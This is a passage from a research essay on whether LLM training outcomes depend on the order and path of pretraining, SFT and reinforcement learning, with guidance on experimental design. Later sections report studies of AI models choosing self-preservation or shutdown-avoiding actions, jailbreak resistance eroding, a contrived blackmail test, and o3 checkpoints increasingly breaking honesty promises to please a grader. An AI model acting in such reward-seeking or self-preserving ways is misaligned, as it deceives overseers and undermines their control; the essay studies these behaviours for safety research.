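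The advantage depends on the model and the task. Resets raised the share of summaries that beat a human-written one from 62.2% to 78.1% for a model with one billion parameters, but made almost no difference for another with 1.5 billion (82.5% without resets and 82.0% with them). On a second task, general instruction following, resets did slightly better than an ordinary penalty at the smallest of three model sizes and worse at the other two. Still, the summarisation runs show that two procedures with the same optimum can end in different policies. The formula gives the result of perfect optimisation, and real runs stop before reaching it.

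### How a start survives without a penalty

Without a KL penalty, the reference policy no longer affects the loss, but the starting weights can still affect the result if the training data allow more than one solution.

Take a model that predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and train it on a single example, with inputs $(1, 1)$ and target 2. The loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2$$

Any two weights that add up to 2 fit the example perfectly. The gradient is the same for both weights, so each step changes them by the same amount and $w_1 - w_2$ stays constant. Gradient descent reaches $(1, 1)$ if it starts from $(0, 0)$, and $(2.5, -0.5)$ if it starts from $(3, 0)$.

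Both models now predict 2 for the training example. For the input $(1, 0)$, the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 2.5. For $(0, 1)$, the first predicts 1 and the second predicts −0.5. A test set in which the two inputs are always equal would not reveal this difference. Small random changes to the starting point wouldn't reveal it either, since every run that begins near $(3, 0)$ ends near $(2.5, -0.5)$.

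More data can remove the effect of the starting weights. If we add a second example with inputs $(1, 0)$ and target 1, only the weights $(1, 1)$ fit both examples. Weight decay can also remove the effect, but slowly. With a penalty of $0.005(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$, the model fits the original example almost perfectly by time 4, when the difference between the weights has only fallen from 3 to 2.88. The difference takes until time 500 to fall to 0.02. A developer who stops training when the loss levels off will keep nearly all of the starting difference.

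Without weight decay, gradient descent in this example finds the solution closest to its starting point. Reinforcement learning seems to have a similar tendency. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues on "RL's Razor", an implicit bias of reinforcement learning towards policies with a small KL divergence from the base model. The starting checkpoint may therefore keep much of its influence even without the explicit penalty.

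Even unlimited training may not remove the effect of the starting checkpoint. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified version of pretraining, SFT and reinforcement learning. In the reinforcement-learning stage, a simple classifier makes $T$ decisions in a row and earns a reward only if all are right. If each decision is right with probability $P$, it earns the reward with probability $P^T$. With six decisions, this is 1 in 64 for a classifier that guesses at random and about 1 in 4 for one with 80% accuracy, so a classifier that has been through SFT begins to improve much sooner.

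Patel and colleagues also found that longer SFT lowered the error that reinforcement learning eventually reached, whereas a poor start only caused a delay in the two-action calculation from the previous section. Their result depends on some simplifications, including weights of constant total size and a learning rate always chosen to maximize immediate progress. In the same model, the amount of pretraining data sets a minimum error for all later stages. This follows partly from the assumption that later stages can't change the features learned in pretraining, although real fine-tuning can change them.

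### Equal scores before reinforcement learning

Two checkpoints can have the same accuracy and respond differently to further training. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, by Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), tests this most directly. In on-policy distillation (OPD), a model writes its own answers and a stronger teacher model scores every token. Acikgoz and colleagues trained copies of one base model with either SFT or OPD, then gave all of them the same RLVR training.

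The main experiment used a base model with four billion parameters and a teacher with 14 billion. SFT and OPD, the two kinds of preparation, used the same mathematics prompts in the same order, except that SFT held back 256 for validation. SFT trained on correct solutions written by the teacher, while OPD trained on the model's own attempts. Several checkpoints from each then went through 260 steps of RLVR apiece.

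The two groups of checkpoints started RLVR with similar accuracy, and the SFT group was slightly ahead on average. The SFT group stopped improving by about step 100, while the OPD group was still improving at step 260. By then, every OPD checkpoint had overtaken every SFT checkpoint. The same happened with two smaller models, as the table of final accuracies shows.

| Model | RLVR after SFT | RLVR after OPD |
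|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 33.4–36.8% | 38.5–43.1% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 23.1–25.7% | 26.7–27.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 18.7–19.6% | 20.1–21.5% |

Only the largest model allows a comparison at equal starting accuracy, because the two smaller models were already more accurate after OPD than after SFT when RLVR began. The ranges cover checkpoints from different points in the training before RLVR, not different seeds. OPD also trained on four answers per prompt and SFT on one, so the two groups differed in the amount of training as well as the method.

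The OPD and SFT checkpoints overlapped in entropy, which measures how varied a policy's answers are, and some SFT checkpoints started with higher entropy than OPD checkpoints but still scored lower after RLVR. The advantage of OPD therefore does not seem to come from more varied answers giving RLVR more to reinforce. Acikgoz and colleagues suggest that OPD helps because it trains the model on the kind of answers it will go on to produce in RLVR, but they did not test this explanation separately.

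Starting accuracy predicted final accuracy better within the OPD group. The checkpoint from step 50 had the highest accuracy both before RLVR and after it (43.1%). Later OPD checkpoints had already lost accuracy, and RLVR recovered only part of that loss, so they finished between 38.5% and 40.8%.

Lu and colleagues also took their web and safety branches, which were nearly equal after SFT, and trained them with RLVR to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. Both learned this simple task equally well, but the safety branch lost far less refusal, as it had in preference tuning. The divergence therefore isn't specific to one training method, and a developer who checked only accuracy on the task would have missed it.

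### When a stronger start leads to a worse result

Acikgoz and colleagues also tried the opposite order, with preparation first and OPD last. The table shows the four-billion-parameter model's accuracy before and after 200 steps of OPD with the same teacher.

| Preparation | Before OPD | After OPD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9% | 29.2% |
| 25 steps of SFT | 30.7% | 29.2% |
| 150 steps of SFT | 33.4% | 35.3% |
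| 348 steps of SFT | 33.9% | 34.5% |
| RLVR | 38.5% | 28.4% |

The model prepared with RLVR started with the highest accuracy and finished with the lowest. During OPD, it moved steadily closer to the teacher's policy, as the distillation objective required. But the teacher's own accuracy was only 42.1%, and by imitating it, the model evidently lost much of what it had learned from RLVR.

OPD reduced the accuracy gap between starting checkpoints with no preparation and those prepared with RLVR from 19.6 points to 0.8, but it did not remove the effect of 150 steps of SFT. Whether OPD looks path-independent therefore depends on which starting checkpoints the researcher compares.

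The teacher's earlier training also affected the result. When the researchers first trained the teacher with RLVR, its accuracy rose to about 57%, and an unprepared student reached 42.2% instead of 29.2%. Adding a short SFT stage for the student raised this to 43.8%. Like a reference policy, the teacher is part of the loss and can be changed by an earlier training stage. These gains required extra training before OPD began.

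In *SRFT*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) directly compared SFT followed by reinforcement learning with the reverse order. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model for mathematics and measured its average accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 34.0% |
| SFT only | 47.3% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 49.4% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 52.5% |
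| Reinforcement learning, then SFT | 37.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, then SFT with a KL penalty | 38.3% |

The two orders ended 15 points apart. When SFT came last, the model scored about ten points below the 47.3% that SFT alone produced. The earlier reinforcement learning was therefore still having a harmful effect, so the gap can't be explained by the final stage simply replacing what came before.

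Fu and colleagues think reinforcement learning made the model less able to learn from later training. After reinforcement learning, the policy was nearly deterministic. SFT then sharply raised its entropy and sharply lowered its accuracy, and entropy stopped falling after about 90 steps. In the base model, entropy rose only briefly under SFT and then kept falling as accuracy improved. These curves fit the explanation but don't establish that low entropy caused the problem. The comparison also covers only one base model, and the averages are reported without the spread across seeds, though a gap of 15 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

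### What a score after SFT can predict

Different teams often handle SFT and reinforcement learning, and the SFT team may hand over the checkpoint with the best score. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues tested this practice in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) by training hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters. In one set of experiments with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RLVR.

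Some ways of improving the SFT score made the final result worse. Eight passes through the same examples gave a better score after SFT than two passes, but a visibly worse one after RLVR. Choosing the shortest examples, which resembled what the model already wrote, also raised the SFT score quickly, but the resulting models gained much less from RLVR than models trained on examples of varied length.

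Kang and colleagues found two better predictors. One was the loss on reasoning examples held out from SFT, which rose when the model had trained too long on the same data. The other was coverage, measured by Pass@k with a large $k$. The new predictors explained up to 50 percentage points more of the variation than the ordinary SFT score.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, studied an extreme case of missing coverage in three small language models that had to combine several simple operations to solve a task. Some checkpoints could carry out every operation reliably but never produced a complete solution during training, and reinforcement learning failed to improve them. After a modest amount of supervised training on complete solutions, reinforcement learning brought large gains. Testing each operation separately would not have revealed this difference between the checkpoints.

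Kang and colleagues also found that giving Qwen3 models more SFT examples substantially raised their scores after SFT but did not change their scores after RLVR. However, training the same models for more passes over their SFT examples lowered the final score. Judged by average accuracy, training was therefore path-independent with respect to the number of SFT examples but not the number of passes over them.

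### Pretraining data about AI behaviour

The effects of choices made before post-training can also last. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether text about AI systems in the pretraining data affects how a model behaves when told it is an AI assistant. They trained versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens. For some versions, they included synthetic documents, about 1% of the training data, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

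They then gave each model questions with two possible actions. The misaligned action would typically help an AI to preserve itself, gain resources or avoid being shut down. The model trained on ordinary data chose it 45% of the time. Adding documents about good behaviour lowered this to 9%, and adding documents about bad behaviour raised it to 51%. On a separate set of questions that the documents didn't cover, the documents about good behaviour lowered the figure from 40% to 6%, while those about bad behaviour had no effect.

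All the models then went through the same SFT, on over two million example conversations, and the same preference tuning, on 270,000 preference pairs. They still differed afterwards. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with ordinary data chose misaligned actions 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with good examples.

The model with bad examples did not follow this pattern. Before post-training it was the worst of the group, but afterwards it chose misaligned actions less often than the model with ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model which has seen more of an undesirable behaviour may be easier to train away from it. If so, a pretraining choice can still affect how the model responds to later training, and its effect on behaviour can reverse.

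This experiment shows only that the effects of pretraining content can survive later training stages. It doesn't isolate the effect of the path, because the models trained on different texts. The error bars cover variation in question wording but not between seeds. The post-training data may also have been a weak test of whether the effects survive. Its safety examples mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, so they did little to train the models to choose differently about power or deception.

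The timing of the documents seems to matter less than their presence. Adding them only in the last tenth of base training gave most of the benefit. A developer could therefore test the effect on an existing base model without repeating all of pretraining.

### When later training erases an earlier stage

Later training can also remove nearly all of what an earlier stage taught. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) reports this in simulated learners, small networks that first learned from people to follow a rule of conduct and then trained in an environment that rewarded only completing the task. Their probability of breaking the rule rose from below 0.007 before the second stage to 0.999 after 500 rounds of it. With each of four learning rates, the probability passed 0.99 after the networks had met each situation no more than five times.

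Replaying all the earlier examples alongside the new task prevented this, and the networks then broke the rule with a probability of at most 0.0001. Replay makes the earlier examples part of the later objective, so whether the network keeps following the rule no longer depends on its starting weights alone.

The same further training can erase one behaviour and preserve another. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) studies models whose pretraining included data about an assistant's values from the start. After post-training, the researchers fine-tuned these models and several others on 60,000 examples from chemistry education. All the models did worse on tests of values, but those with the early data kept their lead.

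The models did not keep their resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. The share of successful attacks rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model, and the early data gave no clear protection. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data brought the share back to about 2%. A researcher who measured only jailbreaks would have concluded that the chemistry stage removed the benefits of the earlier training, but the tests of values led to the opposite conclusion.

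Behaviour from pretraining may generally be harder to erase than behaviour from fine-tuning. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a finding by Ji and colleagues that further fine-tuning quickly erases what a model learned in earlier fine-tuning but has much less effect on what it learned in pretraining. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* cites two other studies with similar results. Pretraining uses far more data than the later stages, so behaviour learned then may last longer because of the amount of training and not because pretraining comes first.

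A model can also stop showing a behaviour while keeping some effects of having learned it. Huang (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that further fine-tuning reversed a model's earlier alignment, but that the model regained it faster when trained on the alignment data again. Until both go through the same training, such a model may be hard to tell apart from one that never learned the behaviour.

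## How to test for path independence, and what each result allows one to conclude

The developer with ten mathematics runs knows that shuffling and sampling made little difference to the final answers. To find out whether the easy-to-hard curriculum mattered, the developer has to train with other curricula. The design of that experiment determines what the developer can conclude from the result.

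### Designing the comparison

A reasonable test has six steps.

1. State the class of paths. It might contain three orders of the same 20,000 problems (easy to hard, hard to easy, and evenly mixed), all starting from one SFT checkpoint. The result will then apply to those three orders and that checkpoint.
2. Choose the measure and the tolerance before training. Two policies might count as the same if they give different answers to at most 5% of the test problems. A developer who waits until the difference turns out to be 6% may find reasons to prefer a tolerance of 10%.
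3. Change the chosen feature and keep the total data fixed. Every curriculum should use each problem equally often, as in the exposure-matched experiments on data order.
4. End every path with the same phase. If one path goes through stages A, B and C and the other through B, A and C, both finish on C, so a difference that survives a long C isn't just an effect of the most recent data. The developer should also measure before C, because a recency effect still counts as path dependence if training would normally stop there.
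5. Train several seeds on each path, and use the same seeds on every path. Matching the seeds removes some of the noise from the comparison. It helps less in reinforcement learning, where two runs with one seed soon sample different answers.
6. Compare the final policies on ordinary problems and on altered ones, then give them all the same further training and compare them again.

For smaller changes, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis propose a design called Branch-and-Hold. A researcher trains a run to a chosen step and saves everything that can affect later training, including the weights, the optimiser's running averages and the position in the data. Two copies continue from there, one unchanged and the other with a single change, such as setting the running averages to zero. Both copies train on identical batches for a limited window, then resume normal training until the end. The researcher compares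 their predictions on a fixed set of inputs after the window and again at the end, and repeats the procedure with several seeds.

The length of the window should depend on the change being tested. For running averages that decay by a factor of 0.99 per step, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis suggest one to two half-lives, or about 70 to 140 steps. To test data order, a researcher can train both copies on the same batches for one pass through the data, changing the order for one copy. At the start of fine-tuning, a researcher can compare copies that keep the optimiser's averages, reset them, or reset them and warm up the learning rate again.

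Measuring the difference between runs both early and at the end of training shows whether training erases or amplifies it. In the two-valley model, a push that moves $x$ from 0.5 to 0.3 creates an early difference of 0.2 and no final difference, while a push to −0.1 creates an early difference of 0.6 and a final difference of 2.

Branch-and-Hold is less useful for testing a whole curriculum. If the data are shuffled, reordering the batches in a window replaces one fairly even mixture with another. The copies also share the same training before the fork, so the comparison can't show whether that training mattered.

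### No significant difference is not equivalence

Suppose the developer trains five seeds on each of two curricula and measures accuracy on altered problems. Accuracy is 0.5 percentage points higher on average with easy-to-hard training, and the five differences between matched runs have a standard deviation of 3 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average difference runs from −3.2 to 4.2 points, which includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant by an ordinary test. But the interval also includes a difference of 4 points, twice what a tolerance of 2 points would allow.

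A non-significant result should not count as evidence of path independence, because researchers would be more likely to get one by training fewer models. Fewer runs give a wider confidence interval, which is more likely to include zero.

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis recommend an equivalence test called TOST (two one-sided tests). It starts from the assumption that the difference is at least as large as the tolerance $\varepsilon$, and the data have to show otherwise. Two policies pass at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the tolerance:

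$$-\varepsilon < \bar\delta - t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} \quad\text{and}\quad \bar\delta + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} < \varepsilon$$

Here $\bar\delta$ is the average difference over $n$ matched seeds, $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences, and $t$ is the 95th percentile of Student's t-distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. The table applies this to four results with a tolerance of 2 points.

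| Seeds | Average difference | Standard deviation | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 3 | −3.2 to 4.2 | −2.4 to 3.4 | Undecided |
| 30 | 0.5 | 3 | −0.6 to 1.6 | −0.4 to 1.4 | Equivalent |
| 30 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.7 to 1.3 | Different, but within tolerance |
| 30 | 4.0 | 3 | 2.9 to 5.1 | 3.1 to 4.9 | Different beyond tolerance |

With a standard deviation of 3, the developer would have needed at least nine seeds to pass this test, so five would have been too few even if the two averages had been identical. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis suggest at least five seeds for small and medium experiments and three for expensive ones. Those numbers may be enough to detect a large effect but will often be too few to establish equivalence.

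They also suggest adding a bootstrap interval, computed by repeatedly resampling the results, when there are few seeds. It should not replace the ordinary interval, because with five seeds a simple bootstrap interval is about a third narrower, and using it alone would make it too easy to conclude equivalence.

The developer should also compare the policies' choices directly. If two easy-first runs typically disagree on 3% of altered problems, and an easy-first run and a hard-first run disagree on 3.2%, changing the curriculum has added little disagreement. If the second figure is 12%, the curriculum matters even if average accuracy is the same.

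### What ten identical results rule out

An equivalence test on averages can also miss a rare run that ends somewhere else. If a share $p$ of all runs would deviate, the probability that $n$ independent runs include no deviation is $(1-p)^n$. The largest share compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs without a deviation | Share of runs that could still deviate |
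|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |

For more than about ten runs, $3/n$ is a good approximation. The formula assumes that the developer compares each run with a standard fixed in advance. If the first of ten runs serves as the standard, only nine comparisons remain and the bound rises to 28%. The 45 pairs among ten runs can't be treated as 45 independent observations because each run appears in nine pairs.

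A small sample of runs can easily miss outliers. Two of van der Wal and colleagues' 50 pretraining runs departed from the training path the others followed. If every run had a 4% chance of doing so, a sample of ten would contain no outliers about two thirds of the time.

The bound applies only to the population the runs came from, such as seeds of one curriculum. A developer with enough compute for thirty runs might instead draw a new combination of curriculum, checkpoint and schedule at random for each one. If none deviates, at most about 10% of runs on paths drawn this way would deviate. A rare combination could still give a different result, so a developer considering a particular alternative should test it directly.

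### Two curricula, two checkpoints and five seeds

Suppose a developer tests two curricula, easy first and hard first, from each of two starting checkpoints, P and Q. With five seeds on each of the four paths, the experiment takes twenty runs. The developer measures the percentage of altered problems on which the policy uses a faulty shortcut, and sets a tolerance of 5 percentage points. The table shows five possible sets of averages, assuming that runs on the same path end within a few points of each other.

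| P, easy first | P, hard first | Q, easy first | Q, hard first | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | No sign that either choice matters |
| 20 | 50 | 20 | 50 | The curriculum matters from both checkpoints |
| 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 | The checkpoint matters and the curriculum does not |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 50 | The curriculum matters only from Q |
| 20 | 50 | 50 | 20 | The effect of the curriculum reverses between checkpoints |

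In the fourth row, a developer who tested the curriculum only from P would miss its effect. In the last row, each curriculum averages 35% over the two checkpoints, so a report that gave only one average per curriculum would show no effect.

If all four averages were 35% but individual runs on each path ranged from 5% to 65%, the procedure would be neither path-robust nor path-independent, but switching the curriculum or the checkpoint would not improve the odds of a good run. If runs varied widely on one path but agreed on the others, the procedure would be path-robust only on the others.

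Twenty runs give more precise estimates of some of these effects than of others. If single runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, the 90% interval for the overall effect of the curriculum extends 2.3 points on either side of the estimate, because all twenty runs contribute to it. The interval extends 3.3 points for the effect from one checkpoint and 4.7 points for the difference between the effects from P and Q. The developer could therefore show that this difference is within the tolerance only if the estimate were within about 0.3 points of zero.

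Each checkpoint also comes from a single earlier run. If P and Q lead to different policies, the starting checkpoint matters, but the cause could be P's recipe or just P's seed. Yang and Park's pretrained copies differed only in chance features, yet generalised very differently after fine-tuning. A claim about the recipes would therefore need several checkpoints from each.

### Cost and the use of small models

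The earlier a choice comes in training, the more compute it takes to test, because the developer has to repeat every later stage. If pretraining takes 100 units of compute, SFT 1 and reinforcement learning 10, then twenty runs that differ only in the reinforcement-learning stage take 200 units, while comparing two pretraining recipes with five seeds each takes 1,110. If the recipes differ only in the last tenth of pretraining, the developer can fork a saved checkpoint there and use 210 units, but learns nothing about seeds or choices before the fork.

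Seven yes-or-no choices allow 128 training paths, but if the choices' effects simply add up, eight well-chosen paths are enough to estimate the average effect of each choice. If the effects don't add up, as in the last two rows of the table of patterns, these estimates can be badly wrong.

Researchers can test far more paths with small models. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained simple agents to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and copies of them then trained on a second object, which gave 96 two-stage agents. They put each of the 108 agents into mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object the agent reached first in 100 attempts per pair. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had trained on.

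The agents' preferences were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted, in about 90% of pairs not used to calculate the scores, which object an agent would choose more often. Agents still preferred features of the first object even when the second stage no longer rewarded those features. If the two objects shared a feature, such as shape, the preference for that feature grew stronger and the agent learned to value the second object's other feature less. In that case, reversing the stages could significantly change the agent's final preferences.

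Brown and Young trained one agent per sequence, so any single reversal could partly reflect chance, and the patterns across many agents are better evidence. The reversed sequences also ended with training on different objects, so recency may explain part of the effect of order, but it can't explain why preferences from the first stage persisted.

They also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training sequence by simulating how a few variables, such as the value placed on each feature, would change during training. The predictions also held for types of sequence that the researchers had not used to fit the model. A similar model for language models would let researchers test a few paths and predict many others. It would be much harder to build, because the behaviour of a language model, unlike objects in a maze, has no short list of known features.

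It is uncertain how well small models can stand in for large ones. In Harwani and Zheng's image experiments, early data did lasting damage only to narrow networks, so a small model may exaggerate path dependence. A small model can also hide path dependence if the behaviour being tested requires a concept the model hasn't learned, such as what a grader is, because the behaviour then won't appear on any path. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis don't claim that their measurements apply to untested training set-ups.

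A sensible compromise is to test many paths at several small sizes, see whether each effect grows or shrinks with size, and repeat the largest effects at full scale. Large effects can be detected with few full-scale runs. Lu and colleagues' web and safety branches differed by 8.2 points in lost refusal, and the standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.8 points in either branch. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of at most 1.1 points, so even one run per branch would probably have shown the gap. The developer would still need an estimate of seed variation at full scale.

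### What each result permits

A procedure can be path-independent over a class, path-robust but path-dependent, or not path-robust at all. The table shows what each of these permits.

| Use | Path-independent over a class | Path-robust but path-dependent | Not path-robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a rerun | Yes | Yes | Only the odds of each outcome |
| Predicting another laboratory's variant | Yes, if the variant is in the class | Only with tests of the features that differ | At most the odds |
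| Trusting an evaluation midway through training | Only with evidence that the property persists | Only with evidence that the property persists | Only with evidence that the property persists |
| Steering by an early intervention | No, if the intervention stays in the class | Yes, if it changes a feature that matters | It may change the odds |
| Reasoning from a simplicity prior alone | Possible, if the prior is correct | No | At most for the odds |

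Path robustness is enough to predict the result of a rerun, but some recipes lack it. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a two-billion-parameter chat model by reinforcement learning and let it set its own reward. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, with one of two wordings of the request for a reward. One model claimed human-like feelings, another became a Party loyalist, and a third produced hyphenated word salad. Someone who had seen a single run could not have predicted the next, though Zhong calls this mostly a toy project and self-chosen rewards are unusual.

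Path robustness is not enough to predict another laboratory's model, because laboratories choose different features of training. One commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post was ready to bet on "basically no path dependence" for most current architectures, because replications had provided a lot of evidence. But replications are strong evidence only about the features that differed between them. Another commenter pointed to "ossification", a finding that a pretrained model can learn less well from a large fine-tuning set than a model trained from scratch. This finding is more relevant because it compares models with different starting points.

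Hebbar and Hubinger thought that under high path dependence, laboratories might have to copy each other's training very exactly to get equally safe models. It may not be obvious which features of the training to copy. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied undesirable traits of Google's Gemini after SFT, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a highly contrived test. They traced these two traits largely to the teacher model that had written the SFT answers. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the answers with those of a different teacher removed the traits, but dropping the prompts did not. A laboratory that copied the prompts but used another teacher might therefore get a model without these traits. Changing the teacher also changes the text of the answers, so this is not purely a change of path.

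Hebbar and Hubinger also saw a possible advantage in path dependence. If alignment and capability were closely linked, a laboratory that altered a safe training procedure would lose both and notice the loss of capability. Lu and colleagues' results count against this hope, because their two branches learned an arithmetic task equally well, but one lost much more of its refusal behavior than the other.

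They expected evaluations midway through training to be more reliable under high path dependence, because early properties would tend to persist. Under low path dependence, a late reorganisation of the network could remove whatever the evaluation had found. This is plausible, but whether properties persist is a separate question from whether paths converge. For example, a path-independent procedure might make every model honest early on and keep it honest, while a path-dependent one might preserve the effect of the curriculum and still reorganise the network near the end. When runs of the same recipe end differently, a reliable midway evaluation would be especially useful, because other runs can't show how the current one will turn out.

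*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence of persistence within runs. It reports that, in eight language models and seven algorithms, a single dominant component of the weight changes accounted for over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. This component changed almost linearly during training, so later checkpoints could be predicted from early ones. The finding concerns reasoning performance, and does not rule out that a steady change in the weights could produce a sudden change in some other behaviour.

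Early intervention works best for steering when training is path-robust but path-dependent, because the intervention then changes the outcome in every run. If training is path-independent over a class, switching to another path in the class doesn't change the outcome, and the developer has to change something outside the class, such as the data or the objective. Hebbar and Hubinger warned that training against a fault midway might only produce "shallow patches" that later training erases, so a test of an intervention has to continue to the end of training.

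Reasoning from a simplicity prior means predicting the final policy by asking which solution is simplest, without following the steps of training. Hebbar and Hubinger argued that this would fail under high path dependence, because training may be unable to reach the simplest solution or may reach another one first. Path independence removes that obstacle but doesn't show that simplicity decides the outcome. If the loss has only one valley, every path ends there, however complicated the solution is. A full record of training may not settle the question either, since Stein and Raidl argue that researchers can have complete access to the learning process and still not understand its dynamics.

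### Reward-seeking in one training run

For questions about alignment, the main difficulty is often finding a measure that can tell the policies apart. A reward-seeking model does what it expects its grader to reward, even if its developers want something else. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves exactly like one that shares their aims.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tune two copies of a model on different sets of synthetic documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. If the copies then behave differently and each follows its own grader, the model is sensitive to what it believes the grader rewards. Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model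 might recognise the test and respond to being tested.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could finish only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise, grader rewards completion | Breaks promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
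|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints also increasingly followed the grader's supposed code-style preferences over those of users or developers. The effect of other authorities' preferences changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to all documents.

An evaluation at the earlier checkpoint, midway through training, would have greatly underestimated how sensitive the later model was to its grader. But all the checkpoints come from one run, so the experiment does not show whether the trend would be the same with another seed, starting checkpoint or order of tasks.

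*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to published checkpoints of Olmo 3 from before and after RLVR and did not replicate the effect seen in o3. The trend in o3 is therefore not a general consequence of RLVR. The two models differ in their pretraining, reinforcement-learning tasks and much else, so the comparison can't show why their results differ.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a more general account. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers verified it empirically across different reinforcement-learning pipelines and models. To show that a trait that spread during one run would also have spread on another path,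 researchers would have to change the path and compare the final models, not just explain why the trait spread in the original run.

Two toy models suggest that the starting checkpoint is worth changing. In *Physics of RL*, whether reward-seeking comes to dominate depends on how diverse the training is and how likely the model was to reason about reward at the start. Each tenfold fall in that starting probability multiplies the diversity needed for reward-seeking to dominate by about the same factor. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer dynamics" and emphasises the properties that a model brings into reinforcement learning from earlier stages of training.

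The design with twenty runs could test this in real language models. Researchers would train two starting checkpoints, one more inclined to reason about graders than the other, on both a varied and a narrow set of tasks, with five seeds for each combination. They could then apply Højmark and colleagues' method to all twenty final policies. If reward-seeking became common in policies trained from one checkpoint but stayed rare in those trained from the other on the same varied tasks, the choice of starting checkpoint would matter, even if all five seeds from each checkpoint agreed.
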